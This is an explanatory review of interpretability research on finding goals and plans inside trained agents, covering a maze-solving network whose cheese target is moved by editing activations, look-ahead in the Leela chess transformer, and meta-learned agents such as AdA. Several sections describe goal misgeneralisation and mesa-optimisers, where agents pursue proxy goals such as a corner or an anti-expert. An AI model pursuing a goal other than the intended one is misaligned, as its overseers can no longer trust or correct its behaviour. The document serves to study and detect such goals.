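# Finding goals and plans inside large meta-learned transformer agents: what carries over from small game-playing networks

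## What counts as finding a goal or a plan inside an agent

A reinforcement-learning agent is usually a neural network that takes in observations of an environment, such as a maze or a game board, and outputs actions. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, determines what it does in each situation by adjusting the network until its actions earn a high score. The result is a very long list of numbers, and it is hard to see how they produce the agent's behavior. Interpretability researchers study how they do, including whether a trained agent contains anything that deserves to be called a goal or a plan, where in the network it is, and whether changing it changes what the agent does.

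Researchers have had some success locating goals and plans in small agents, and have redirected the agents by editing what they found. These networks had about one to a few million parameters, and each was built for one kind of maze or puzzle. Nobody has yet shown that the same methods work on agents trained across vast sets of generated tasks. The main example of such an agent is AdA, DeepMind's Adaptive Agent, a large transformer that picks up each new task from its memory of earlier attempts. Size is one obstacle, but a bigger one may be that "the goal" could mean several different things inside an agent that learns while it acts, so a method that finds one of them may miss the others.

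### Weights, activations and memory

The trained network, taken as a function from what the agent has observed to its next action, is the *policy*. Beck, Vuorio and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, write it as $\pi(a|s)$, the probability of taking action $a$ in state $s$. After each action the environment returns a number, the *reward*, and training pushes the policy towards a high *return*:

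$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t r_t$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The network contains two kinds of numbers. Training sets the *weights*, which then stay fixed. The network computes its *activations* from each input, so they change as the input changes.

Convolutional networks suit inputs laid out as a grid. The network slides a small filter, a patch of weights a few squares wide, across the input and applies the same weights at every position. The result is another grid, in which an activation near the top left mostly reflects the top left of the input. This makes a goal easier to find, because the network can represent a target's location with activations at the matching position. A plain convolutional network has no memory, so its output depends only on the current frame.

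At each timestep, a recurrent network combines the new observation $x_t$ with its hidden state, the activations carried forward from the previous step: $h_t = F(h_{t-1}, x_t)$. Everything it retains of the past has to fit into that fixed-size state. The LSTM is a common type of recurrent network. In a ConvLSTM, convolutions update a grid of memory cells, so each cell still matches a place on the board. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, found plans in a ConvLSTM agent that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban.

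Transformers handle the past differently. Their input is a sequence of *tokens*, each of which may be one square of the board, as in a chess network, or one timestep, as in AdA. The network uses a mechanism called attention to score the tokens for relevance, turn the scores into coefficients that add up to one, and mix the tokens' contents in those proportions. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Hoppmann and Scholz, 2026) describes the resulting working memory as a weighted sum, $z = \sum_i \alpha_i f(o_i)$, where each $o_i$ is one recorded step of experience, $f$ is a learned linear function and the $\alpha_i$ are the coefficients. AdA uses a variant called Transformer-XL, which also caches activations from earlier timesteps and attends to them later. When tokens are timesteps, this design does not tie activations to places in the world.

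### Learning with the weights fixed

A two-armed bandit is a pair of levers that give rewards with different probabilities. Suppose one arm gives a reward 90 per cent of the time and the other 10 per cent, and a coin toss before each episode decides which is which. A policy without memory is rewarded on half its pulls on average, whichever arms it chooses. Because the better arm can change from one episode to the next, the weights cannot store which arm it is, only a procedure for finding out.

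*Meta-reinforcement learning* (meta-RL) trains an agent across many such tasks so that it learns each new one from experience held in memory, with its weights fixed. *RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) describes this as using a slow, ordinary learning algorithm to encode a fast one in the weights of a recurrent network. Beck and colleagues call the slow process the outer loop and the fast one the inner loop. AdA's developers use *trial* for one attempt at a task and *episode* for a run of trials through which the agent keeps its memory; Beck and colleagues reverse the two terms. *Adaptation* is the improvement over trials that comes from memory.

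The bandit also shows what an adapting agent needs to remember. Before the first pull, the probability that the left arm is the good one is 0.5. If the left arm pays, Bayes' rule raises it to $0.9/(0.9+0.1) = 0.9$, and a second payout raises it to $0.81/(0.81+0.01)$, about 0.99. This probability is a *belief state* because it summarizes all the information in the history about which task the agent is in. The best policy in such a setting must depend on either the full history or a summary like this one. Only an experiment can settle whether a trained network has learned to use the full history, a belief state, or some rough substitute for them.

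Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to Reinforcement Learn*, trained an LSTM with 48 hidden units on two-armed bandits, redrawing the payout probabilities for every 100-trial episode. The network received its last action, the last reward and the trial number. After 20,000 episodes, they froze the weights and tested it on 300 new episodes. It lost less reward than two standard hand-written algorithms, Thompson sampling and UCB, and somewhat more than the Gittins index, the optimal benchmark. These results are averages over the best five of 100 hyperparameter settings, so they show what the method can achieve but not how reliably. Networks that did not receive the reward as input performed at chance.

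A researcher can therefore find the information that the left arm is better this time only in the agent's activations, and only once the episode is under way.

### The supplied goal and the pursued goal

The bandit agent receives no instructions, but agents such as AdA receive a description of the goal from the environment as part of their input. This is the *supplied goal*. The *pursued goal* is the outcome that the agent's internal computation steers towards. The two can differ because reward depends on what the agent does, and different internal aims can produce the same actions.

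*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) describes an agent trained in mazes where it earns a reward of 1 for reaching a door, and every door is red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward, so the reward does not favor either aim during training. In a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, the two aims would lead the agent to different places. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) recounts a similar case that happened in practice, in which an agent rewarded only for collecting a coin learned to go to the end of the level, because the two coincided in training.

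Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, define goal misgeneralisation as a failure in which a model in a new setting still has the capabilities that the intended goal requires, but its behaviour fits some other goal instead. They provisionally count a model as having a capability if a little tuning would bring it out. Their main example is loosely a meta-learning agent, which has to visit coloured spheres in an order it does not know. In training, an expert bot often accompanies the agent and visits the spheres in the correct order. When they replaced the expert at test time with an "anti-expert" that visits the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed it and kept collecting penalties, even though the penalties were part of its observations. It scored far worse than a random policy. When they instead flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the edge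 of the map, which is a capability failure and not evidence about the agent's goals.

More varied training can remove such a failure. In one of Shah and colleagues' grid worlds, agents trained on 25-step episodes kept gathering shields after the monsters were gone, but agents trained on 100-step episodes, which were long enough to include time without monsters, did not. This is some reason to expect less misgeneralisation from an agent trained on billions of tasks. But variety helps only with the features that vary, and every set of tasks, however large, has some features that never change.

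Shah and colleagues' definition concerns behaviour and does not require an internal representation of a goal. Hubinger and colleagues instead define an *optimiser* by its internal process. It searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective that it explicitly represents. A bottle cap is not an optimiser, because the search that produced its design was done by a person and not by the cap. If training, itself an optimiser, produces a network that is also an optimiser, that network is a *mesa-optimiser* and its objective is the mesa-objective. A policy can misgeneralise without any search, and a mesa-optimiser may have exactly the objective its designers intended. Meta-RL need not produce a mesa-optimiser, since a network could play bandits well by keeping a tally for each arm and pulling the arm with the highest tally.

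Hubinger and colleagues do argue that varied tasks favour search. In their toy model, training has a budget $P$ of optimisation to spend on $N$ kinds of task, each of which needs its own policy. It can spread the budget over the tasks, or it can spend $f(x)$ of it on a network that does an amount $x$ of optimising for itself on whatever task it meets. The best choice is

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \; \frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

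If $f$ is smooth and rises ever more steeply, the optimum lies where $f'(x) = N$, or at whatever ceiling the budget imposes. More kinds of task justify more internal search. The authors also expected memory to help, since a network that stores intermediate results has longer to compute. The model suggests that AdA is a good place to look for planning, but it is weak evidence that planning is there. This is because tasks that share the same objects and physics do not each need a separate policy, and because the authors call many of the model's assumptions questionable.

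An agent can pursue a goal that no search procedure uses as its objective. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) uses a looser notion, the internally represented goal, which includes both explicit reward models and learned representations that play a similar role. This notion is closer to what experiments on trained agents can test.

### Three grades of evidence

A *plan* is an internal representation of future actions or their effects that the network forms and evaluates before acting, and that influences the action. Bush and colleagues call an agent a planner only if all these conditions hold. Evidence that an agent has a plan or a goal can come from behaviour, decoding or intervention, and these differ considerably in strength.

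Behaviour that looks planned is the weakest evidence of a plan. In another of Wang and colleagues' experiments, the agent chose among eleven arms. One of the first ten gave a reward of 5, the other nine gave 1, and the eleventh gave a small reward that indicated which arm was the valuable one. The trained agent pulled the eleventh arm first, although its expected reward was 0.55, compared with 1.4 for one of the first ten, and then immediately pulled the valuable arm. The rule "pull arm eleven, then the arm it indicates" is enough to produce this apparent foresight, because the informative arm was the same in every episode.

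Wang and colleagues' "two-step task" was a more deliberate test. One first action leads to state A 75 per cent of the time and to state B otherwise, and the other action reverses the odds. In each episode, either A or B is the state that usually gives a reward. An agent that repeats rewarded actions will repeat its choice after any reward, whereas an agent that plans with a model of the task will switch if the reward followed the less likely transition, as the trained network did. Wang and colleagues noted that this pattern has other interpretations. For example, an agent could make the same choices by following stored rules such as "after a reward in A, choose the action that usually leads to A", without looking ahead when it acts.

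Decoding goes inside the network. A *linear probe* is a linear classifier that a researcher trains to read a chosen property from the activations. For activations $g \in \mathbb{R}^d$ it computes one score per class,

$$l_k = w_k^{\top} g$$

and predicts the class with the highest score. The vector $w_k$ is a direction in activation space, and the score measures how far the current activations point along it. With the bandit agent, the classes could be "left arm better" and "right arm better".

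A probe can succeed even if the network doesn't use the information the probe reads. Belinkov (2021) explains in *Probing Classifiers* that researchers train the probe separately, after the network, so its accuracy measures what information is present in the activations, not whether that information affects the output. Some of the accuracy may not come from anything the network learned, because probes can extract a surprising amount from networks with random weights, and a flexible probe can memorise its training labels. Researchers therefore usually compare the probe with a second one trained on shuffled labels, or with one trained on the raw observation to see how much the network's own processing adds. Belinkov also reports a more direct test, in which Elazar and colleagues erased properties from a language model's activations by removing every direction that a series of probes had found.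 Erasing a property that probes could read accurately did not necessarily reduce the model's performance much. In an earlier study, however, Giulianelli and colleagues improved a model's grammar by nudging its activations along a probe's gradient. Probes therefore sometimes find information the network uses, but high accuracy isn't enough to show that a particular probe has done so.

Probes have two further limits that matter for goals in particular. Belinkov points out that a researcher has to name the property in advance, so a probe cannot detect a goal that its designer didn't include among its classes. The second limit arises whenever the goal is part of the input. Some layer will almost certainly carry the supplied goal, and a probe that reads it there shows only that the input reached that layer. To learn which goal the agent is pursuing, the researcher needs cases where the supplied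 goal and the pursued goal call for different actions, like the maze with blue doors.

The strongest evidence comes from a *causal intervention*, which means deliberately changing activations or weights to see whether behaviour changes as the hypothesis predicts. A common form adds a multiple of a probe's direction, $\alpha w_k$, to the activations $g$, giving $g' = g + \alpha w_k$. A change in behaviour proves little on its own, since damage to almost any important part of a network will change behaviour. An agent that wanders or freezes after the edit may only be damaged. The result is persuasive when the agent competently does what the hypothesis predicted and an edit of equal size in a random direction has no such effect.

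Even when an edit changes the agent's behaviour, a researcher can be wrong about what the edit changed. Suppose the left arm has been giving rewards and a researcher pushes the bandit agent's hidden state towards "right arm better". If the agent then pulls the right arm, the edit may have altered its belief about the task or only forced its next action. The following trials can distinguish these possibilities. If the belief changed, the agent should keep pulling the right arm for a while, then return to the left once the right arm has failed to give a reward often enough.

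## A maze-solving convolutional network whose target can be moved

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) built something close to the red-door maze thought experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained an agent, shown as a mouse, to find cheese in randomly generated mazes, and they always put the cheese in the top-right corner. When they put it in random places after training, the agent ignored it and went to the corner. The agent could still find its way through a maze, so this was goal misgeneralisation and not a loss of skill.

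Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the cheese at a random spot in a larger top-right region. The larger the region, the better the agent did when the cheese could be anywhere, although it kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined the inside of the network trained with the 5×5 region. This network was a good choice because running to the corner is not enough to earn the reward in that version, as one of the researchers pointed out in the discussion under the earlier online post of the same name. The cheese could be on any free square of the region, so the network had to learn something about cheese as well as the corner.

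The network has 3.5 million parameters in 15 convolutional layers, and no memory. At each step it receives a 64×64-pixel colour picture of the maze and outputs probabilities for moving in each of the four directions and for staying put. Training used 100,000 mazes and 200 million steps. Reaching the cheese gave a reward of 10 and ended the episode.

### Cheese or corner

In many mazes the agent comes to a fork where one path leads to the cheese and the other to the top-right corner. Mini and colleagues call this fork the decision square. They ran the agent in 10,000 mazes and kept the 5,239 that had a decision square and had the cheese outside the training region. The agent reached the cheese in about 71 per cent of them. In most of the others it headed for the corner, and in a few it went to neither.

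Three distances helped predict whether the agent would go for the cheese: the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner, the number of steps from the fork to the cheese, and the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese. The agent was less likely to go for the cheese as any of these grew. A regression on all three predicted the outcome correctly 82.4 per cent of the time, compared with 71.4 per cent for always guessing "cheese".

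The third distance is the surprising one, because the behaviour of an agent that simply maximised discounted reward would depend on how many steps away the cheese was, not how near it looked in the picture. Mini and colleagues conclude that visual closeness helps to trigger cheese-seeking, though they are more cautious about this factor than about the number of steps. The evidence is also weaker than for the other two distances, because steps and straight-line distance are strongly correlated (0.886), and dropping either one from the regression lowers accuracy by less than a percentage point.

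The researchers describe the network as having several goals that depend on context. But a single rule that weighs the cheese against the corner by distance would produce much the same choices. Behaviour alone can't rule out such a rule, so they had to look at the network's activations.

### Eleven channels that follow the cheese

A *channel* is the grid of activations that one filter produces. Mini and colleagues looked at a layer about halfway through the network. The layer has 128 channels of 16×16 activations, or 32,768 activations in all. They compared the channels for the same maze with the cheese in different places. By eye, they found 11 channels whose positive activations moved with the cheese.

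That shows only that the information is present. To find out whether the network uses it, they *resampled* the eleven channels. They ran the network on a second maze, copied the channels' activations, and inserted them while the network was processing the first maze. If the channels matter only because they carry the cheese's location, copying from a maze with the cheese in the same place should change nothing, even though the walls are different. Copying from a maze with the cheese elsewhere should make the agent act as if the cheese had moved.

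Across 200 mazes, copying from a maze with a different cheese location changed the most likely action at the decision square 40 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent when the location was the same. The gap supports the hypothesis, but the 11 per cent shows that the channels also carry something else that affects the action.

A second measurement gave weaker support. Averaged over every free square in 30 mazes, the swap changed the action probabilities by 1.26 per cent when the cheese location was random and 0.88 per cent when it was the same. For eleven other random channels, the figures were 0.54 and 0.60 per cent. So only the chosen channels were sensitive to where the cheese was, but the difference was small, and Mini and colleagues say it is somewhat weaker than they would expect if the hypothesis were entirely accurate. They point out that this average can't distinguish many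 tiny changes from a few large ones at important squares. That is a fair defence, since most squares in a maze are corridor, where the agent has little choice.

### Moving the target

If the rest of the network gets the cheese's location from these channels, then writing a false location into them should send the agent there. Mini and colleagues tested this without retraining the network. They changed one activation out of 32,768, setting channel 55, one of the eleven, to +5.5 at the grid position that matched their chosen spot in the maze, and let the rest of the network run as usual. The agent often went to that spot and ignored the real cheese.

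It did not always work. To measure how well it did, they removed the cheese, targeted each free square in turn, and computed a score for the shortest path from the start to that square:

$$P = \left(\prod_{i=0}^{n-1} \pi(a_i \mid s_i)\right)^{1/n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of steps and $\pi(a_i|s_i)$ is the probability that the agent takes the correct action at step $i$. The score is the geometric mean of these probabilities, so a path's length alone does not lower its score. On 13×13 mazes, the average score was 0.647 when they edited only channel 55 and 0.695 when they edited all eleven channels.

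These numbers are per-step probabilities, not success rates. An agent that took the correct action with probability 0.647 at every step would complete a ten-step path without a mistake only about 1 per cent of the time ($0.647^{10} \approx 0.013$). It might still arrive after some wrong moves, but the score doesn't count that. An agent that picked among the five actions at random would score 0.2.

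The score depends heavily on how far the target is from the agent's usual path. The agent starts at the bottom left and usually heads for the top right. According to a graph in a web summary of the paper by Turner, Mini and colleagues (2023), the score is about 0.9 for targets on that path, falls below 0.3 for targets 25 steps away, and levels off at around 0.2. The edit accounts for only part of the 0.9, because the agent would have gone that way regardless. A second graph corrects for this by dividing by the unedited agent's score. It shows that the edit multiplies the score by up to five near the path and by less further away, though it still raises the score on average at every distance. The average score also falls as the mazes get bigger, whichever set of channels the researchers edit.

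The closest figure to an ordinary success rate is a rough estimate from one of the researchers. In the comments under the post, a reader asked how often the team could send the mouse to the far corners of the largest mazes. The researcher estimated 50 per cent for the top left and about 14 per cent for the bottom right, but said he hadn't calculated the rates.

Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than any of the edits. Mini and colleagues take this to suggest that the network has other ways of tracking cheese that they did not find.

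### Subtracting the cheese

Their other method needs no search for channels. They ran the network twice on the same maze with the mouse at the start, once with the cheese and once without, and subtracted one set of activations from the other:

$$v = A(\text{maze, cheese, start}) - A(\text{maze, no cheese, start})$$

They then subtracted this "cheese vector" from the layer's activations at every step. At the starting square the result is trivial, since $A - v$ is what the network would compute if there were no cheese. Once the mouse moves, the activations change but the vector stays fixed, so the subtraction is not guaranteed to keep working. In tests on 100 mazes it mostly did, substantially reducing the probability of turning towards the cheese at the decision square.

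Adding the vector did nothing, however. If it represented a general desire for cheese, adding it should have made the agent pursue cheese more strongly. A better explanation is that subtracting the vector hides the cheese at one location, while adding it signals cheese that the network has already detected. This would also explain why a vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position, and why, in some mazes, subtracting the vector made the agent behave just as it did when the researchers removed the cheese. In a few mazes the agent behaved differently, so hiding the cheese isn't the whole effect.

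The team made a "top-right vector" in a similar way, from a maze and a copy altered so that a path reached further into the top-right corner. Adding it drew the agent towards the corner, and subtracting it had no clear effect. Adding this vector while subtracting the cheese vector produced both effects, which surprised the team. This result is modest evidence that the network handles the cheese and the corner somewhat separately.

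### A goal, or a belief about where the cheese is?

Mini and colleagues call their finding a goal representation. A reader in the online discussion objected that channel 55 might encode only the agent's belief about where the cheese is. One of the researchers replied that "cheese-seeking motivation" is shorthand for whatever part of the computation draws the agent to a place that normally contains cheese, so changing the believed location is one way to change the motivation. The reader accepted that motivation must ultimately reduce to simple operations but doubted that editing beliefs would give reliable control over a smarter agent with complicated plans, and the researcher agreed.

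The experiments favour the reader's description of the channels. When the activations came from a maze with cheese near the training region, the agent went to the false location. When the cheese in that maze was far from the training region, the agent usually ignored the false location and went to the corner, as it tends to do when real cheese is that far away. The edit therefore changed where the cheese seemed to be, but not how the network trades off the cheese against the corner. In this report's terms, the channels hold the location of a possible target, and later layers determine whether the agent pursues it.

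In a maze with one object, it is hard to separate a network's encoding of which object to seek from its encodings of where that object is and where to move. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) distinguishes them in a robot model. The researchers instructed the model to pick up a banana and tried to make it pick up an apple instead. By swapping activations between runs, they traced the target to three sites in the network. One encodes which object the instruction asks for, another where each object appears in the image, and the third where the arm should move. The maze agent never receives an instruction and never has a second object to choose.

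We also can't tell from the channels which features of the cheese the network responds to. Langosco and colleagues trained another maze agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89 per cent of the time, so it had apparently learned "yellow" more than "line". *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) found that shape usually mattered more than colour. Brown and Young trained 108 convolutional maze agents on objects of various shapes and colours, some on one object and some on two in succession, then let each agent choose between pairs of objects. Agents trained on a second object were still somewhat attracted to features of the first. The study measured only behaviour, but it implies that a channel active at the cheese could be responding to colour, shape or both,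 and moving the cheese won't show which.

### Why the method worked here

The cheese vector was possible because the cheese is a single visible object that the researchers could add to the picture or remove. Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2026), in *Policy Gradient Steering*, study a case without such an object. Their agent, also a network without memory, crosses a small grid to a goal by an upper or a lower route, and they wanted it to prefer the upper one. They collected activations from trips along each route and used the difference to steer the agent, much as Mini and colleagues had done with cheese and no cheese.

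The difference vector did not make the agent take the upper route more often. The agent took it 43 per cent of the time unedited and 41 per cent with the vector. Two more elaborate methods based on the same kind of contrast did little better. The contrast fails because the agent receives the same observation at the fork whichever way it is about to go, so its activations $h$ are identical and the difference is $h - h = 0$. The activations differ only after the turn, when they reflect where the agent is and not why it went there. Poupart and colleagues got the agent to take the upper route 82 per cent of the time with a different method, which calculates how the activations would have to change to make the desired action more likely.

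The other advantage was the network's layout. Unlike AdA's activations, each channel is a small map of the maze, so the team could recognise the cheese-tracking channels by looking at them and choose which activation to edit based on where they wanted the mouse to go.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses a rebuilt version of the maze, with new code and simpler wall generation, to test a training method meant to stop agents from learning to seek the corner instead of the cheese. Mini and colleagues give only limited evidence on whether a newly trained network would develop the same kind of cheese-tracking channels. They checked the behavioural pattern in more than a dozen of Langosco and colleagues' networks, but the channels they report come from one.

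## A chess transformer that looks ahead

The maze network uses convolutions, which tie its activations to places. A transformer's activations need not be tied to places, because attention can carry information from any token to any other within a single layer. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) searches for plans in a chess-playing transformer and finds that the network tends to store information about a future move at the square where the piece will land.

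The transformer comes from Leela Chess Zero (Leela), the strongest chess engine built around a neural network. Leela normally combines the network with a separate search through possible continuations. Jenner and colleagues studied the network alone, which takes one position and outputs a probability for every legal move in a single pass. A slightly smaller Leela network playing without search reached a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess, well beyond most amateurs but below the best humans.

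### One token per square

The network has 109 million parameters in 15 layers. Each of the 64 squares is a token, and each layer has 24 attention *heads*, separate attention mechanisms that run in parallel with their own weights. To score a move, the network combines the final activations on only the square the piece leaves and the square it lands on. The researchers therefore suspected that the network might also store future moves on the squares those moves involve.

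The training targets come from Monte Carlo tree search, a procedure that explores lines of play from the current position and returns more often to moves that look promising. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, explain that training pushes the policy $\pi$ to match the share of visits each move received. If the search visited move $m$ a total of $N(m)$ times, the quantity to minimise is

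$$L = -\sum_m \frac{N(m)}{\sum_{m'} N(m')} \log \pi(m)$$

The version of the network that Jenner and colleagues studied learned from searches that an earlier model ran. Training therefore pushed it to predict, in one pass, the result of a search through future moves. It could have done this by learning to look ahead or by learning which features of a position usually go with which search results.

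### Puzzles that a weaker network fails

Strong players handle many positions without calculating, and Leela might too, so Jenner and colleagues selected positions where look-ahead seemed most likely. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with one winning move and a known best line of at least three moves. They counted each side's turn as a move, so the player solving the puzzle makes the first and third moves and the opponent makes the second.

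They then kept only the puzzles that passed three filters. A much smaller network, with 390,000 parameters, had to give each of the player's moves a probability of at most 10 per cent, since otherwise simple patterns might be enough to solve the puzzle. Leela had to give each of those moves at least 50 per cent, because if it chose a different line, they would not know which one to look for inside the network. The small network also had to give the opponent's reply at least 50 per cent, since nobody can predict the third move without knowing the second.

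Only 22,500 puzzles, or 2.5 per cent, were left. In 83 per cent of them, compared with 47 per cent before filtering, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. The effects below are generally weaker in the remaining 17 per cent. Jenner adds, in an online post with the same title as the paper, that the mechanisms seem much less common in random positions. The experiments can therefore show that Leela sometimes looks ahead, but not how much its everyday play depends on looking ahead.

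### Knight to g6

In one of the puzzles, White wins by moving a knight to g6, where Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn. White then moves a rook from d4 to h4 for checkmate. Nothing happens on h4 until this third move, so a network that does not look ahead has less obvious reason to rely on activations at that square.

To find out which squares mattered, Jenner and colleagues used *activation patching*, the same basic technique as resampling the cheese channels in the maze. For each puzzle they made a corrupted copy of the board by adding or removing a pawn or moving another piece. To isolate differences that only the stronger network detected, they chose changes that made Leela's output stop favoring the winning move but hardly affected the small network. They then copied the activations for one square at one layer from the corrupted run into the original run.

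In the knight puzzle, patching had the largest effect at h6 in an early layer, at h4 in the middle layers, and at g6 in a late layer. The effects at h6 and g6 are unsurprising, because the two boards differ only at h6 and the network reads off the knight move at g6. The effect at h4 is expected if the network looks ahead.

The pattern held across the dataset. Jenner and colleagues measured effects in log odds, $\ln(p/(1-p))$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct move. At layer 10, patching the landing square of the third move lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. The largest effect in each puzzle from any other square, excluding the altered square and the landing square of the first move, averaged 0.55.

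The researchers found no similar trace of the opponent's reply. They don't know why, but they suggest that the reply is usually obvious in these puzzles.

### From future moves to the present one

The information on h4 has to reach g6 to affect the choice of the knight move. Jenner and colleagues patched the output of every attention head in turn, and one head in layer 12, L12H12, had by far the largest average effect. For each position, a head computes a 64 × 64 table of coefficients that determine how much information moves to each square from every other square. In L12H12, the coefficient for moving information from the third move's landing square to the first move's landing square was often large.

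In over a tenth of the puzzles, setting this one coefficient in head L12H12 to zero cut the correct move's log odds by over 1.5. A fall of 1.5 would take a move's probability from 50 per cent to 18 per cent. Zeroing the head's other 4,095 coefficients together had a much smaller effect. But when the first two moves land on different squares, zeroing the other coefficients has the larger effect, so L12H12 may do something else in those positions.

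Other heads appear to compute the consequences of future moves. By inspecting examples, the team found 78 heads, out of 360, whose attention follows the legal moves of a knight, bishop or rook. They then blocked information from leaving the third move's landing square, but only through the heads for the piece making that move, such as the rook heads for a rook move. They left the link to the piece's starting square intact, so the network could still represent the move itself.

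This test used puzzles that continue beyond the third move. In 60 per cent of them, the log odds of the best move fell by at least 1.5. Blocking the heads for other pieces, or a random square, had little effect. This is the most specific causal result, because general damage would not depend on whether the blocked heads matched a piece that had not yet moved.

The last test was a probe that scores pairs of squares, in imitation of L12H12:

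$$\Pr(t_3 = y \mid t_1) = \operatorname{softmax}_y\left(h_y^{\top} U^{\top} V h_{t_1} + c\right)$$

Here $t_1$ and $t_3$ are the landing squares of the first and third moves, $h_y$ denotes the activations on square $y$, and $U$, $V$ and $c$ are learned. The softmax turns the 64 scores into probabilities. A second probe of the same form predicts the piece's starting square.

After layer 12, the probe was right on 92 per cent of held-out puzzles, compared with 15 per cent for a probe on a randomly initialised copy of Leela. The paper describes this as predicting the move two turns ahead, but its accuracy curve covers only the landing square. The 92 per cent figure also depends on the filters, which kept only puzzles that Leela solves and whose replies are easy to predict.

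### Look-ahead or learned patterns?

A reader of Jenner's post objected that a network could produce these results by recognising patterns that span several moves. It might learn that the knight move to g6 works when the king is on h8 and a rook can reach the h-file, but not when a black knight guards h4 or a black bishop can drop back to h6. Such a network would also need information about h4, so patching that square would impair its play too. The reader suggested testing for true look-ahead with combinations the network had never seen.

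Jenner replied that there is a continuum from memorising particular squares to applying a fully general algorithm, and guessed that Leela is somewhere in the middle. He thought the attention heads were better evidence for general mechanisms, since the same heads work in many different positions. The reader accepted that the network has general circuits for how pieces move, but argued that a pattern recogniser would use those too. The experiments don't settle this disagreement, because they show that information about a future move affects the present one, but not that the network would handle an unfamiliar combination.

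*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the tests on the same network to longer lines. Cruz found traces of the player's fifth move, and weaker ones of the seventh, with both patching and probes. Head L12H12 appeared to respond to the same arrangement of landing squares whether it occurred in moves one to three or three to five, which is evidence against the network having memorised a separate rule for each stage. But the head mattered much less in puzzles with other arrangements, and in some of those no single head mattered much.

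Jenner and colleagues tested only one line of play per puzzle, so they claim look-ahead but not *search*, which would involve comparing possible lines. Cruz looked for such comparison in 609 puzzles where Leela was about evenly split between two good lines. Patching the third move of one line often made the first move of the other more likely. We would expect this if Leela chose between the lines based on the strength of their later moves, but Cruz concedes that sophisticated pattern matching could also explain his results.

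### When later layers overrule the answer

Sandmann and colleagues asked what Leela would play if its computation stopped early. They passed the activations after each layer straight to the part of the network that outputs moves, a method called the *logit lens*. In a tournament between the resulting players, the rating levelled off near 1,000 in the middle layers, then climbed to 2,268 for the full network. The ranking of moves changes substantially in the last few layers, so the network does not simply become more certain of the same answer with depth.

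Leela's top choice sometimes changes from the correct move to a wrong one between an intermediate layer and the output. Sandmann and colleagues found 8,648 puzzles where this happened. They repeated Jenner and colleagues' three tests on these puzzles and found the same signs of look-ahead, with somewhat smaller causal effects. A probe could still predict the third move with up to 79 per cent accuracy, compared with 90 per cent in puzzles Leela solved. So Leela can represent the winning line, and that representation can raise the probability of the winning move, but Leela can still play a different move.

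When the researchers ran the training search on these puzzles, the search gave the correct move 93 per cent of its visits on average, so the training objective doesn't explain the mistake. They attribute it to a learned preference for safe moves, since most of the correct solutions involve a sacrifice and Leela usually played a quiet move instead. To test this, they shifted the activations at layer 13 in a direction that made the network less sensitive to the opponent's threats. Leela then solved 71.7 per cent of the puzzles where it had made this mistake. Random directions had much less effect.

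That supports a role for caution, but the edit did more than restore answers that later layers had replaced. On a general set of puzzles, the edited network also solved 34.4 per cent of those that no layer had solved before. Puzzles tend to reward bold moves, so a network that played more boldly in general would do better on them. With the edit, Leela solved 519 new puzzles but failed 129 that it had previously solved.

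### Editing what the network represents about a square

In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied BT4, a newer Leela network. They trained simplified replacements for BT4's layers, in which only a few *features*, or learned directions in activation space, are active at a time. They could then change one feature on one square and measure the effect on the chosen move. This method doesn't require researchers to name a property in advance.

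In Lin and colleagues' main example, White can checkmate immediately by taking the pawn on h7 with the queen, but the network gave this move a probability of only 28.8 per cent. One feature marks squares that a black rook defends along its row. It was active on g7 but not on h7, which the rook does not defend. When they copied the feature's activation to h7, the probability of the checkmate fell to 9.3 per cent. This edit is similar to writing a false cheese location into the maze network.

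Lin and colleagues also report finding look-ahead in one position. Across many positions, they compared the 100 most influential features for each of the network's top two moves and found an average overlap of about 7 per cent. The network therefore seems to assess candidate moves largely in parallel, which fits Cruz's findings. Separate features alone do not show, however, that it compares whole sequences of moves.

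Which layers contain the important attention heads can also depend on the input. Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, studied Maia-3, an eight-layer network trained to imitate human players of a given rating, which it receives as an input. Litman removed each attention head in turn and measured how much the score of a move changed. For moves that attack the king and queen at once, raising the rating from 700 to 2500 increased the average depth of the important heads by 0.5 to 0.9 layers, with the weights fixed. The shift was no larger for checkmates in three than for checkmates in one, so it is not clear evidence of looking further ahead. However, a map of the important heads made at one rating may be wrong at another, which is a concern for any agent that receives its goal as an input.

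### What made chess easier

These experiments concern plans much more than goals. In his post, Jenner doubts that Leela contains an explicit objective that someone could replace to redirect its search. He also says one could not determine from the results whether the network is trying to win or pursuing something that usually coincides with winning.

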